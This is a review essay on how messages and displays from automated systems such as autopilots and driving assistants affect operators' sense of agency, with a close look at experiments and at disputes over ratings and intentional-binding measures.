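# How information from an automated system affects the operator's sense of agency

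## The sense of agency and what automation does to it

The sense of agency is the feeling of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. Psychologists have mostly studied it with simple movements, such as pressing a key that produces a tone. It is also relevant to operators, the people who use or supervise an automated system, such as pilots with an autopilot, drivers with a steering assistant, or staff who act on a computer's recommendation. These systems take over some of the decisions and actions, and operators often feel less in control of the result than people who act alone. Information from the system about its next action, its confidence, its goals or the result can raise or lower that feeling.

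Suppose an autopilot is following a planned route when another aircraft appears ahead. The autopilot selects a new heading, turns the aircraft and displays a message that the conflict is over. The pilot had some actual control over the turn, because she could have switched the autopilot off at any moment, but that doesn't determine whether she feels that she caused it.

A person can feel more or less control than they actually have. *The experience of agency* (Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss, 2013) describes an experiment in which participants kept their arms still while another person's arms moved where their own would normally appear. Participants who heard instructions announcing each movement reported feeling control over the other person's arms. *Sense of agency in health and disease* (Moore and Fletcher, 2012) describes a nearly opposite case, anarchic hand syndrome, a neurological condition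 in which a patient's own hand makes purposeful movements that the patient does not feel able to direct or stop.

### From intention to effect

Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022), in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, place the sense of agency along a chain from intention to action to effect. For example, a pilot intends to avoid another aircraft, turns a heading control, and sees their own aircraft turn. Automation can take over any step in this chain. It can also add a delay or an intermediate step between the operator's action and its effect.

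For a long time the dominant explanation of how the feeling arises was the comparator model, which psychologists borrowed from research on motor control. For someone steering a cursor with a joystick, it works like this:

1. The person wants a particular effect, say the cursor moving right.
2. The brain computes a motor command that should produce it.
3. The command goes to the muscles, and a copy of it goes to an internal "forward model", which predicts what the person is about to see and feel.
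4. The hand moves the stick, and the cursor moves.
5. The brain compares the predicted effect with the observed one. A match produces a sense of agency, and the larger the mismatch, the weaker the feeling.

On this model, a delay between action and effect weakens felt control because the effect arrives later than the forward model predicts. The model also gives reason to expect automation to weaken felt control, because a machine that delays, corrects or replaces the operator's commands creates mismatches between predicted and actual effects. Even an intermediate step between action and effect can matter. In *The Sense of Agency as Tracking Control*, Caspar, Desantis and colleagues (2016) had participants' finger movements trigger both a robot hand and a tone. On an indirect measure of agency, the link between action and tone was stronger when the tone was the one participants had learned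 to expect, but only if the robot hand had moved the same finger as the participant.

The comparator model fits supervision less well. A pilot who only watches issues no motor command, so the forward model has no input. The participants in the experiment with the borrowed arms issued no motor command either. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (Wen, Kuroki and Asama, 2019) therefore suggests that the comparison that matters for drivers is a higher-level one, between the car's movement and what the driver intended.

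*Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* (Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues, 2025) goes further and questions whether motor predictions are needed at all. In each of its two experiments, 16 people moved a pen across a covered tablet towards a target on a screen, without seeing the cursor. The target then turned green for a hit or red for a miss, but the colour was sometimes false. Participants rated how responsible they felt for the colour on a scale from 0 to 100.

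The comparator model predicts high ratings whenever the colour fits the movement, including red after a real miss. A goal-based model predicts high ratings after green, however good or bad the movement was. The ratings fit the goal-based model better. In the statistical models, the coefficient for seeing the intended colour was 10.41 in the first experiment and 19.25 in the second, compared with −1.87 and 0.62 for seeing the correct colour. However, green also signalled a good outcome, and Schreiner and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out people simply taking credit for good outcomes.

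Part of the sense of agency arises while a person is choosing an action, before the action has any effect. Across three experiments, *Investigating the Prospective Sense of Agency* found that making it harder for people to choose an action lowered their judgements of agency. An operator who carries out the system's choice skips much of this stage.

### Weighing several cues at once

If predictions, goals, results and announcements can all influence the sense of agency, the brain needs a way to combine them. Synofzik and colleagues distinguish the feeling of agency, an automatic registration that "I did this", from the judgement of agency, a belief that also draws on context and background knowledge. They propose that at both levels the brain weights each available cue by how reliable it is in the situation. A message on a display can be one of these cues.

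Moore and Fletcher take the mathematics from research on perception, where it describes how people combine sight and touch to judge an object's size. Each cue $i$ yields an estimate $\hat{S}_i$ with variance $\sigma_i^2$, and the combined estimate is a weighted average:

$$\hat{S} = \sum_i w_i \hat{S}_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{1/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2}$$

The weights add up to one. A noisy cue has a large variance, so it gets little weight. If the cues' errors are independent, the combined estimate has a variance of $1/\sum_j (1/\sigma_j^2)$, which is smaller than the variance of any single cue.

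Suppose, with illustrative numbers throughout, that a pilot nudges the heading control just as the autopilot begins a turn of its own. Her estimate of who caused the turn can run from 0 ("the autopilot did it") to 100 ("I did it"). Her movement signals give an estimate of 70, but they are vague because the two events overlap, so the standard deviation is 30. The message "Autopilot turning right" gives an estimate of 20, with a standard deviation of 15. The variances are 900 and 225. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance gives weights of 0.2 and 0.8, and the combined estimate is 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 20 = 30.

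Now change the message to "Turning right on your command", which suggests 90 with the same standard deviation. The combined estimate jumps to 86. If her own signals had been sharp, with a standard deviation of 7.5, the weights would have swapped and the wording would have mattered much less:

| Pilot's own signals (estimate 70) | "Autopilot turning right" (20) | "Turning right on your command" (90) |
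|---|---|---|
| Vague, standard deviation 30 | 30 | 86 |
| Sharp, standard deviation 7.5 | 60 | 74 |

If the account is right, messages from the system should affect operators' sense of control most when they do the least by hand, as supervisors do.

Expectations enter too. In the Bayesian version that Moore and Fletcher favour, the sense of agency is a posterior belief, proportional to the likelihood of each cue multiplied by a prior:

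$$p(A \mid c_1, c_2) \propto p(c_1 \mid A)\,p(c_2 \mid A)\,p(A)$$

Here $A$ stands for agency and $c_1$ and $c_2$ for the cues. Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the cues are independent once $A$ is fixed, which will not always hold. In the numerical example, the prior acts as a third estimate. Suppose the pilot has learned from long experience that the autopilot makes most turns, giving a prior of 10 with a standard deviation of 15. If her own signals are vague, the message that her command caused the turn would then raise the estimate to only about 52, instead of 86.

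The evidence for this account comes partly from experiments in which researchers prime people with the effect of a movement before it occurs. Moore and Fletcher report that such primes shift an indirect measure of agency more when the movement is involuntary, as the formula predicts when internal signals are weak. They concede that the evidence remains indirect. A direct test would vary the reliability of two agency cues independently, as earlier researchers did for sight and touch.

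Most of this theory is based on people who move something. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (2026) points out that both the theories and the measures favour bodily acts and their outcomes. This limits how well they apply to a person who mainly approves or rejects what a machine proposes.

### An autopilot that takes over step by step

The level of automation is how much of the deciding and acting the system does, from none to all. For road vehicles, the engineering body SAE International defines six levels. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while the driver does the rest. At Level 3, it does all the driving but may signal the driver to intervene, and at Level 5 it needs no driver.

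*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) brought the sense of agency into this field with a flight simulator experiment. Thirteen people from ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, none with particular expertise in flying, watched their aircraft follow a flight path until another aircraft appeared in the way. The system marked the other aircraft with a red circle. The participant or the system then had to choose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and press a button to engage it. A green light and a short sound confirmed the engagement, and 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds later a message showed whether the conflict was resolved.

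The system detected the conflict in every condition. The four levels differed in who did the rest:

| Level | Choosing the heading | Setting it | Engaging it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Participant | Participant | Participant |
| Automatic decision | System | Participant | Participant |
| Automatic decision and setting | System | System | Participant |
| Full automation | System | System | System |

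Each participant completed nine trials at each level, with the levels in random order. After each block of nine, participants gave an explicit measure of agency by rating from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the avoiding manoeuvre. After every trial, they also estimated the time between engagement and result. These estimates measured intentional binding, the perceived shortening of the time between an action and its effect, which researchers use as an indirect and disputed sign of agency.

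Ratings fell (F(3,36) = 46.2, partial η² = 0.79) and interval estimates rose (F(3,36) = 26.2, partial η² = 0.69) with each increase in automation. Berberian and colleagues interpret the rise in interval estimates as a gradual loss of agency. The effect on interval estimates appeared at the two longer delays but not at 750 milliseconds. Within each person, ratings and estimates moved in opposite directions across the four levels, with a mean correlation of −0.84.

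That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because each person's coefficient is calculated from four points and the level of automation drove both measures. It shows that both measures respond to the level of automation, but not that someone who feels more in control at a given level also shows more binding at that level. The ratings may also partly reflect how much of the work participants had done, since they could see this for themselves.

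The most informative comparison is probably among the three levels of automation at which the participant pressed the button. The button press and the event that followed were the same at each level, but who had chosen and set the heading beforehand differed. Felt control still fell as automation increased, which fits the idea that choosing and preparing an action contribute to it. Full automation is harder to compare with the other levels because participants didn't press the button and instead timed the interval from the light and sound.

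### Assistance that raises felt control

Three years later, an experiment in Tokyo appeared to find the opposite. In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015) asked 17 students to steer a moving dot into a square as fast as possible, using the left and right keys. The dot responded after 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. In half of the 60 trials, once the dot was heading roughly towards the square, the computer helped by ignoring key presses that would have turned it away. After each trial, participants rated their control over the dot from 1 to 9.

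The computer discarded 31.5% of key presses when the delay was 100 milliseconds, 43.5% at 400 milliseconds and 50.4% at 700 milliseconds. Participants still felt more in control with assistance than without it at the two longer delays. At 100 milliseconds, assistance made no difference to their ratings and did not improve performance. Only one participant noticed that many commands had no effect while the dot moved straight towards the square.

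In a path model of the data, the whole effect of assistance on felt control ran through better performance. The direct path had a coefficient of 0.00, and the path through performance had one of 0.13. Wen and colleagues call this process goal-directed inference, in which people who reach their goal conclude that they must have been in control. The model cannot establish that better performance caused the increase in felt control, because the experimenters measured both as outcomes. *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency* (Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe, 2018) does support a separate role for success. In that study, the target's colour, which changed unpredictably, determined whether a trial counted as a success. Participants gave higher control ratings after successful trials, although their steering had been almost identical in successful and unsuccessful ones.

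Pagliari and colleagues describe a similar experiment in which participants knew about the assistance in advance and still felt more in control, so the effect does not depend on hiding the help. They also report a driving simulator study in which assisted drivers felt less agency than drivers steering manually, so continuous steering with assistance does not always increase the sense of agency.

### Where the gain turns into a loss

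In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021) looked for the point at which more automation starts to reduce the sense of agency. Participants used a joystick to keep a thin cursor on the centre of a bar that moved unpredictably across the screen. The computer removed a set percentage of the distance between the cursor and the centre, so at 33% automation every error shrank by a third. Under full automation the cursor stayed on the centre whatever the participant did, but it disappeared if they stopped moving the joystick for more than a second. Nobody told participants about the automation. After each trial they rated, from 1 to 7, how much control they had felt and how well they had performed.

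Two groups of 30 people covered different parts of the range:

| Automation | Felt control compared with manual control | Rated performance compared with manual control |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | Higher | Higher |
| 66% | No significant difference | Higher |
| 80%, 85%, 90% | No significant difference | Higher |
| 95% | Lower | Higher |
| 100% | Lower | Higher |

People's sense of control rose with a little automation, stayed roughly level over a wide range, and dropped somewhere above 90% automation. Their ratings of their own performance kept rising up to full automation. Ueda and colleagues conclude that designing a system to leave the operator a small contribution may be enough to preserve the sense of agency.

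I would not apply the 90% figure to other systems, and it does not contradict the aircraft result. It is a share of tracking error in one joystick task, whereas the levels in the aircraft experiment are based on how many steps the system took over. Ueda and colleagues expect the turning point to depend on the equipment. They suggest that operators of a tanker that responds slowly to its helm might keep their sense of agency at even higher levels, because they can hardly tell what their own commands would have done.

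Automated assistance affects the sense of agency in two opposing ways. When the computer corrects the cursor, the result improves, which is evidence that the operator is in control. But the cursor also follows the operator's hand less closely, which is evidence against it. Ueda and colleagues explain the point at which more assistance starts to reduce the sense of agency by a shift in how much each cue counts. With light assistance, success counts for more because the discrepancy between hand and cursor is small and hard to detect. Participants never see where their own cursor would have gone. Near full automation, the discrepancy is obvious. A follow-up analysis was consistent with this explanation, as participants felt less control the further the displayed cursor strayed from their actual joystick movements.

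The goal-based model of Schreiner and colleagues could explain this pattern too. A participant who tracks a target for several seconds also has goals for the movement itself, and these are not met when the cursor does not follow the hand. The joystick data therefore do not distinguish between the two models.

In the aircraft experiment, by contrast, participants could see the system take over whole steps and leave them with less to do. Pagliari and colleagues conclude that the amount of control left to the operator matters more than the level of automation as such. *Sense of Control in Supervision Tasks of Automated Systems* (Berberian, Le Blaye and colleagues, 2012) reports an earlier experiment in which participants shared control of a semi-automated robot that had to get past obstacles to reach a target. The operator's authority was set at 30%, 50% or 70%, and felt control depended on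 both that share and how well the task went.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

Operators who supervise an automated system have difficulty noticing its failures and taking back control, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Bainbridge (1983) described how automation can expand the operator's problems, because designers take away the routine work and leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (2026) stresses that systems that very rarely fail turn active controllers into passive supervisors, whose few interventions are critically important.

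Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, describes two aviation cases. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine. The autopilot compensated for the resulting pull to the right until it reached its limit. The crew then had too little time to work out the cause, and the aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it. In the second case, from a 1987 incident report, an autopilot was compensating for a fuel leak that had unbalanced the wings. The crew found out because the second officer remarked on a puzzling fuel reading. The captain then saw that the autopilot had been turning the control wheel to the right.

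Norman blames missing feedback, not automation itself. He imagines that the captain had handed the aircraft to the first officer instead. The captain would have been just as far from the controls, but the first officer would probably have mentioned having to correct more and more. Norman also cites a crash that involved no automation, in which a first officer failed to realise that his captain was incapacitated, partly because that captain hardly ever answered callouts anyway. In the fuel leak, the information was available in the cockpit, in the position of the wheel, but nothing drew attention to it.

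Human-factors researchers usually attribute the out-of-the-loop problem to declining vigilance, excessive trust in the system and a poor grasp of its current state. In their review, Berberian and colleagues propose a weakened sense of agency as a further cause. The aircraft experiment could not test this because no participant had to detect a failure or take over from the system, and the paper leaves the link between felt control and performance to future work. Wen, Kuroki and Asama raise a related worry that drivers who feel no agency over a Level 2 car may behave as if it were Level 3 and stop supervising it.

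Pagliari and colleagues connect this proposal with Norman's. Automated systems tend to set off chains of events that operators cannot predict, and operators who do not know what a system is trying to do cannot relate its current state to its goal. In their view, this opacity is one reason automation reduces operators' feeling of control, and the problem grows with AI systems that derive their decision rules from data. If they are right, better information could restore some of that feeling without returning any control to the operator. Le Goff, Rey and colleagues based two experiments on this idea in *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, telling operators what the system was about to do.

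The robot experiment suggests that such information does not always increase the sense of agency. Some participants' displays showed the direction and speed the automation was commanding and what it had detected, but this made no difference to how much control they felt. An arrow on the robot already showed which way it was heading, so the extra display may have added little.

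## How felt control is measured

Researchers measure whether a message or display changes an operator's sense of agency in two main ways. They ask people to rate how much control they felt, or to judge how much time passed between an action and its outcome. The two methods sometimes give opposite results, and psychologists disagree about whether the time judgements reflect agency at all.

### Ratings

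Researchers measure agency explicitly with a rating question, but they word it differently. Berberian and colleagues asked participants how strongly they felt they had caused a manoeuvre, Wen and colleagues asked about control over a dot, and Schreiner and colleagues asked about responsibility for a colour. These questions can have different answers. A pilot who presses a button to accept the autopilot's heading causes the turn but may feel she had little control over where the aircraft went.

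Participants also give their ratings only after all the actions and outcomes are over, as Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) point out in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*. By then they know how the trial went and can reason backwards from it. The participants of Oishi and colleagues, who reported more control after a success although they had steered almost identically, may have done this. A rating alone can't separate what someone felt while acting from what they concluded afterwards.

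Participants' wish to please the experimenter is another problem. If an experimenter adds an explanation to a system and then asks people how much control they felt, most can guess what the explanation is for, and some will answer accordingly.

People who have no control don't reliably choose the bottom of the scale. In *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026), participants in one condition merely watched a circle stop growing by itself. They still rated their control at 32 on average, on a scale from 1 ("No Control") to 100 ("Full Control"), with a standard deviation just as large. The difference between conditions is therefore more useful than a single average, which means little on its own.

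A person can also feel little control while working hard to keep it, like a driver on an icy road. In *Control used and control felt*, Potts and Carlson (2019) had participants click on targets of different sizes with a mouse. One group reported what percentage of their total control they had used, and another reported how much in control they had been. As the targets got harder to hit, the first group reported using more control and the second reported feeling less in control. A second experiment, in which conflicting cues made the response harder to select, gave a similar result.

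This distinction may explain some contradictory findings. People usually report feeling less in control when a task is harder. But when asked whether they or the computer caused the result, they sometimes credit themselves more on harder tasks, perhaps because they treat their own effort as evidence that they caused it. Automation usually reduces effort, so an operator might truthfully report feeling more in control while using less control.

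### Intentional binding, step by step

Researchers use time judgements to measure intentional binding. In the simplest version, a trial runs like this:

1. The participant presses a key at a moment of their own choosing.
2. The computer waits, say for 750 milliseconds.
3. A tone sounds.
4. The participant estimates, in milliseconds, how long the gap between press and tone lasted.

The researcher then subtracts the actual interval from the estimated one:

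$$\text{estimation error} = t_{\text{estimated}} - t_{\text{actual}}$$

Suppose a participant acting alone estimates the 750-millisecond gap at 640 milliseconds, an error of −110 milliseconds (640 − 750). With an automated assistant, the same person estimates 720 milliseconds, an error of −30. The gap seemed 80 milliseconds shorter when the person acted alone, so a researcher who accepts the measure would conclude that the assistant reduced the sense of agency.

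The difference between conditions matters more than whether the errors are positive or negative. Someone who overestimates all short intervals might say 860 milliseconds when working alone and 940 with the assistant. The errors are +110 and +190, but the difference is again 80 milliseconds. People also tend to overestimate the shortest intervals in a series and underestimate the longest, so a fair comparison uses the same delays in both conditions.

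The idea that a more negative error indicates more agency goes back to an experiment that Haggard and colleagues published in 2002. According to Tanaka (2024), in *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling*, a key press and its tone seemed closer together when people pressed voluntarily, but further apart when a magnetic pulse to the brain triggered the movement. Researchers inferred that the compression of the perceived interval was specific to intentional action and began to use it as a stand-in for the sense of agency. The measure is appealing because participants estimate milliseconds instead of answering a question about control, so they have less opportunity to give the answer the experimenter seems to want.

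Haggard and colleagues used a clock instead of direct estimates. As *Decoding time from space* explains, participants watch a rotating pointer and report where it was when they pressed the key or heard the tone. In baseline trials, only the press or the tone occurs, and in the other trials both occur. If people report the press 15 milliseconds later and the tone 45 milliseconds earlier when the two occur together, the perceived gap has shrunk by 60 milliseconds. The method shows which event's perceived time shifted, but it takes longer than direct estimates and demands a lot of visual attention, which makes it awkward to use with someone who is also flying an aircraft.

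Both versions work best with delays of under a second or so. In *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, Limerick, Coyle and Moore (2014) recommended binding to designers partly because many computer interactions happen on that timescale, but warned that it may not suit much slower tasks. Much supervisory work is that slow; an autopilot, for example, can take minutes to change course.

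Binding is also a poor measure of any one person's sense of agency, so it would be a mistake to use it to identify the pilots who feel least in control. *Intentional binding: unintentional artifact?*, a conference abstract, reports two datasets in which the group averages showed the usual pattern, but 15 of 35 participants in one and 11 of 20 in the other had an average shift in the wrong direction for either the action or the outcome.

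### Does binding reflect intention?

Critics argue that people perceive two events as closer together in time, an effect called binding, when they believe that one caused the other or can predict the timing well, whether or not anyone acted intentionally. In 2019 Suzuki and colleagues tested this in virtual reality. Participants pressed a virtual button themselves, watched a copy of their own hand press it while their real hand stayed still, or saw the button go down with no hand present. NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019), a blog post presenting the study's side, reports evidence that binding was the same with the fake hand as with a real press. The post acknowledges that the fake-hand condition lacked the bodily sensation of moving as well as the intention.

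Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding*, kept that sensation in. Participants either pressed a key themselves, had the experimenter push their finger down onto it, or observed an external event without moving. In all three conditions a cross disappeared from the screen beforehand, so that people could predict the first event about equally well. A tone or a light followed after 150, 450 or 750 milliseconds. The paper's preprint, Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2023), *No Evidence in Favour of the Existence of 'Intentional' Binding*, gives these average estimates, from 43 people in each experiment:

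| First event | Estimated gap before a tone | Estimated gap before a light |
|---|---|---|
| Own key press | 287 ms | 245 ms |
| Finger pushed by the experimenter | 303 ms | 238 ms |
| External event, no movement | 336 ms | 274 ms |

If intention shortens perceived time, people should give lower time estimates after their own press than after their finger is pushed. Kong and colleagues compared the two with Bayes factors, which express how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than its rival. By convention, values above 3 support an effect and values below 1/3 support its absence. The Bayes factor was 0.82 with the tone, which is inconclusive, and 0.15 with the light, which is evidence against an effect. Moving did seem to matter, since people gave lower estimates after either kind of movement than after an external event, with both the tone and the light. However, the evidence for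 the pushed finger was inconclusive with the tone.

The title somewhat overstates the result. Kong and colleagues based their expectations on an earlier study's largest binding effect, 122.5 milliseconds. If they had set that figure below about 57 milliseconds, the evidence against intentional binding in the experiment with the light would have been inconclusive, so a small effect of intention could exist.

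Defenders of the measure have replied mainly to the fake-hand study. Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding – Is it just causal binding?*, repeated it in three experiments with 26 people each. In all three, participants gave lower estimates for their own press than for the fake hand, by 64, 36 and 32 milliseconds, with Bayes factors of about 3,194, 9.5 and 4.1. The experiments did not reproduce the extra compression that Suzuki and colleagues had reported for a fake hand compared with no hand. Wiesing and Zimmermann conclude that binding depends on intention. They had expected people's tendency to give answers close to the average to explain the disagreement between the studies, but their data did not support this, and they now suspect the cause was the hand tracker in the original study.

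Wiesing and Zimmermann's participants moved in one condition and sat still in the other, with no condition in which their fingers were pushed. In the experiments by Kong and colleagues, moving lowered estimates by roughly 30 to 50 milliseconds compared with not moving, which is about the size of most of the differences that Wiesing and Zimmermann found. Wiesing and Zimmermann's results count against the claim by Suzuki and colleagues but don't answer the challenge from Kong and colleagues.

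Electrical stimulation is a better test in this respect because a current can move the finger without any intention. *The effect of electrical muscle stimulation on intentional binding and explicit sense of agency* reports that the perceived timing of the action differed clearly between voluntary and stimulated movements, and attributes the difference to intention. That interpretation holds only if participants could anticipate both kinds of movement equally well.

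Tanaka tested an account that may reconcile some of this. In this account, the brain estimates how likely it is that an action and an event share a cause, and the more likely this seems, the closer together it places them in time. Intention could be one piece of evidence for this estimate, along with the delay and the person's beliefs about the device. Binding would then indicate how strongly someone links an action to a result. That link is part of the sense of agency, but people can also perceive one between two events that don't involve them.

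### An artificial partner that might step in

Le and colleagues defend a modest use of binding, in which researchers compare voluntary actions under closely matched conditions. In their online task, participants pressed the space bar to stop a growing circle. They lost fewer points the longer they waited, but lost the most if the circle turned red. In some blocks they worked with "Bobby", a program the experimenters introduced as an artificial partner that could also stop the circle. Bobby acted on at most 30% of trials, and only once the circle was over 80% of its full size.

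When a participant stopped the circle, a tone sounded, and after 600, 800 or 1,000 milliseconds the circle turned green. Participants then held down the space bar for as long as they thought this delay had lasted, and rated their control over the outcome. Le and colleagues divided the reproduced time by the actual time instead of subtracting, so a ratio below 1 means compression, with the delay reproduced as shorter than it was. They analysed only trials in which the participant had acted. The first experiment included 123 people after exclusions. The second included 102, used slightly longer delays and added a condition in which Bobby watched but could not act.

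| Condition | Time ratio, first experiment | Control rating, first experiment | Time ratio, second experiment | Control rating, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.98 | 69 | 0.89 | 72 |
| Bobby only watching | not tested | not tested | 0.87 | 70 |
| Bobby able to act | 0.91 | 63 | 0.84 | 62 |

People reported less control but showed more binding when they had a partner who could act. For a one-second gap, the ratios in the first experiment correspond to errors of −20 milliseconds when participants were alone and −90 milliseconds with Bobby. Le and colleagues suggest that stopping the circle became more of a choice when participants could have left it to Bobby, which strengthened the link between action and effect. They suggest that having to consider what Bobby might do also made the decision harder and spread the responsibility, which lowered participants' ratings of control.

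The drop in ratings is better supported than the increase in binding. The drop was medium-sized in the second experiment (d = 0.58), and ratings were also clearly lower than when Bobby only watched. The binding effects were small (d = 0.24 and 0.28), and the Bayes factor for both experiments together only just reached 3. Binding did not differ significantly between when Bobby could act and when Bobby only watched, so the data do not establish that Bobby's ability to act caused the increase in binding. The order of events also makes the two measures harder to separate, because participants saw how many points they had lost and read who had stopped the circle before they reproduced the interval.

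Online time judgements in general are also open to doubt. In *Method matters*, Silver, Tatler and colleagues (2026) had separate groups either type an estimate of the interval or reproduce it with key presses, at seven delays between 200 and 2,600 milliseconds. At five of the seven delays, the difference between acting and watching depended on the method. Where a difference appeared, participants judged the interval as shorter when they watched, the opposite of binding. They attribute this reversal partly to a flaw in their watching condition, in which a sudden change on the screen marked the start of the interval more sharply than a participant's own finger movement could. This flaw does not explain why the two methods disagreed.

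### Giving a computer an instruction

An operator who gives a command to an automated system starts a chain of events and leaves the last step to the machine. Didion and colleagues studied such chains in two online experiments. The first had 35 participants after exclusions. A key press produced a beep, then a synthetic voice announced a direction, and a square moved that way. On each trial, participants estimated the time between two successive events. Errors were negative for the interval between press and beep, close to zero between beep and voice, and positive between voice and movement.

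The second experiment omitted the beep and made the movement part of a game. A ghost-like character moved left or right and won or lost 10 points. With a specific instruction, participants pressed an arrow key, and the voice repeated their choice. With a general instruction, they pressed the space bar, and the computer picked a direction at random. After 18 trials, participants also rated from 0 to 4 how much they felt they had caused the character to move.

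Among the 47 people in the analysis, the average error was −41.9 milliseconds between press and voice (p = 0.006) and +30.6 milliseconds between voice and movement (p = 0.059). Whether the instruction was specific or general made no significant difference to these errors but a large difference to the ratings. People mostly said they had caused the movement when they had chosen its direction. They mostly said they had not when the computer had chosen, even if they won points, so success alone does not explain the ratings.

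Didion and colleagues conclude that people had an immediate feeling of agency over the computer's response but not over the final outcome, and that designers who want users to take responsibility should prompt them to reflect. The ratings support the part about judgement, but the evidence for the part about feeling is weaker. It comes from the errors that remained after a regression removed the influence of interval length. These residuals average about zero across the whole dataset, so if the average for one gap is negative, the other must be positive. The result shows that the gap after the key press seemed relatively shorter, not that people perceived the later gap without any compression, though the raw errors in the first experiment showed a similar pattern.

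The two gaps also began differently, the first with the participant's own finger movement and the second with a computer's voice. Given the findings of Kong and colleagues, one would expect shorter estimates after a movement whether or not the person felt any agency.

The ratings varied with who had chosen, but binding did not. *Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026), a theoretical paper about magicians who steer a spectator's choice, argues that binding concerns the link between an action and its outcome and does not directly indicate whether people experience the choice itself as their own. Earlier experiments conflict. One found more binding when people had more options, while another found that choice changed ratings but not binding. This is a serious limitation of binding for studying decision aids, which influence the choice but often leave the key press and its effect unchanged.

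The measures can disagree even when a person acts alone, with no partner or chain of commands. In *True or false*, participants pressed a key that made dots appear. When more dots appeared, participants rated their agency higher, but the interval between the key press and the dots also seemed longer to them, which is normally taken as a sign of less agency.

### Which conclusions need both measures

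Ratings alone can show that operators reported more control with one display than with another, provided the question was about control and not effort or blame. Ratings and binding must agree to support the stronger claims that a message changed the experience of acting and not just the operator's later judgment of it, or that a rise in ratings reflects more than success or a wish to please. Binding alone, including in experiments where a system displays its confidence, supports only a claim about how closely people link an action with its result.

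Agreement between the measures is most informative when the conditions being compared involve the same movement, the same delays and equally predictable events. Three of the four automation levels in Berberian and colleagues' aircraft experiment come close to meeting this standard, but under full automation the missing button press could by itself have lengthened the time estimates. When the measures conflict, as with Bobby, the conflict is itself a finding, and averaging the measures or picking the more convenient one would hide it.

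Researchers often record trust, acceptability and delegation in the same experiments as agency, but none of these is a measure of agency. Trust is a belief about how the system will behave, and a passenger can trust a pilot completely without feeling any control over the aircraft. Acceptability is how useful and satisfying operators judge a system to be, and they may like a system because it spares them from controlling anything. Delegation is how often operators choose to hand a decision to the system. They may do so because they feel powerless, because the system is better at the task, or because they are tired, and some keep a firm sense of control because they can take the task back at any time. Brain responses to feedback measure outcome monitoring, which is distinct from felt control but may change along with it.

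## Messages before the action: announcements, warnings and suggestions

A message that arrives before an action contains no information about the result, so it can affect how much control the operator feels only by changing how she chooses the action or what she expects it to do.

A message's effect on the operator's sense of agency depends on whose action it is about. "Autopilot turning right in five seconds" announces what the system will do, so the pilot can anticipate it. "Turn right now" directs the pilot's own action and so makes part of the choice for her. Several experiments suggest that people feel less control when they notice a system steering them. There is some reason to expect announcements to increase the feeling of control, but the evidence for that is less direct.

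### Easy choices and hidden arrows

Action-selection fluency is how easily a person settles on an action before performing it. Wenke and colleagues found a way to change it without people noticing, by flashing hidden arrows before a simple key press. Chambon, Sidarus and Haggard (2014), in *From action intentions to action effects*, review this work. In later versions of the task, a trial runs roughly like this:

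1. An arrow pointing left or right appears for 17 milliseconds.
2. After another 34 milliseconds, a second arrow appears for 250 milliseconds. It masks the first arrow, so participants don't consciously see it, and it shows them which key to press.
3. The participant presses the left or right key.
4. After a delay of 100 to 700 milliseconds, a coloured circle appears.
5. The participant rates how much control they felt over the circle, for example from 1 to 8.

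The hidden arrow is compatible if it points the same way as the visible one and incompatible if it points the other way. People respond faster after a compatible arrow because it has already nudged them towards the correct key.

In the original experiment, participants rated their control at the end of each block of trials, and they gave higher ratings for colours that followed compatible arrows. The comparator model does not easily explain this result. The colour depended on whether the response matched the hidden arrow, so participants could not predict it from the key they had pressed. A compatible arrow therefore gave them no better prediction to compare with the actual colour than an incompatible one did.

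Chambon and Haggard tested whether people felt more in control simply because they noticed they had responded quickly. They lengthened the gap between the mask and the visible arrow, which makes compatible arrows slow people down instead of speeding them up. Participants still reported more control after compatible arrows, even though they responded more slowly and made more errors.

Brain imaging also indicates that the effect arises before people see the result of their action. Chambon and colleagues studied the angular gyrus, a region of the parietal cortex that responds when an action and its outcome don't match. On trials with incompatible arrows, the more active this region was, the less control people later reported. This link appeared while participants were selecting the action, not when they saw the colour.

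Participants had the same influence over the colours in both conditions, so the extra feeling of control after compatible arrows was an illusion. Chambon and colleagues think it is usually a helpful one, since people who know at once what to do can generally predict what will happen. An operator can't always rely on that link, because a display that makes a choice feel easy could raise her sense of agency without giving her more control.

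### How large and how general the effect is

*Integrating prospective and retrospective cues to the sense of agency* (Sidarus, Vuorre and Haggard, 2017) pooled seven experiments in which people rated their control after every trial. Four used hidden arrows. The other three used visible distractors, and participants responded to the middle letter of a row. The choice is easy in SSSSS and harder in HHSHH, where the surrounding letters call for the other key.

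Their statistical model treats each rating as a proportion $p$ of the highest possible rating and works with its log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Compatible cues raised the log-odds by 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.22). The model's baseline was 0.39, halfway between the two conditions, which gives

$$p_{\text{compatible}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.47}} \approx 0.62, \qquad p_{\text{incompatible}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.31}} \approx 0.58$$

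The difference is consistent across the seven experiments but small, about a third of a point on a nine-point scale.

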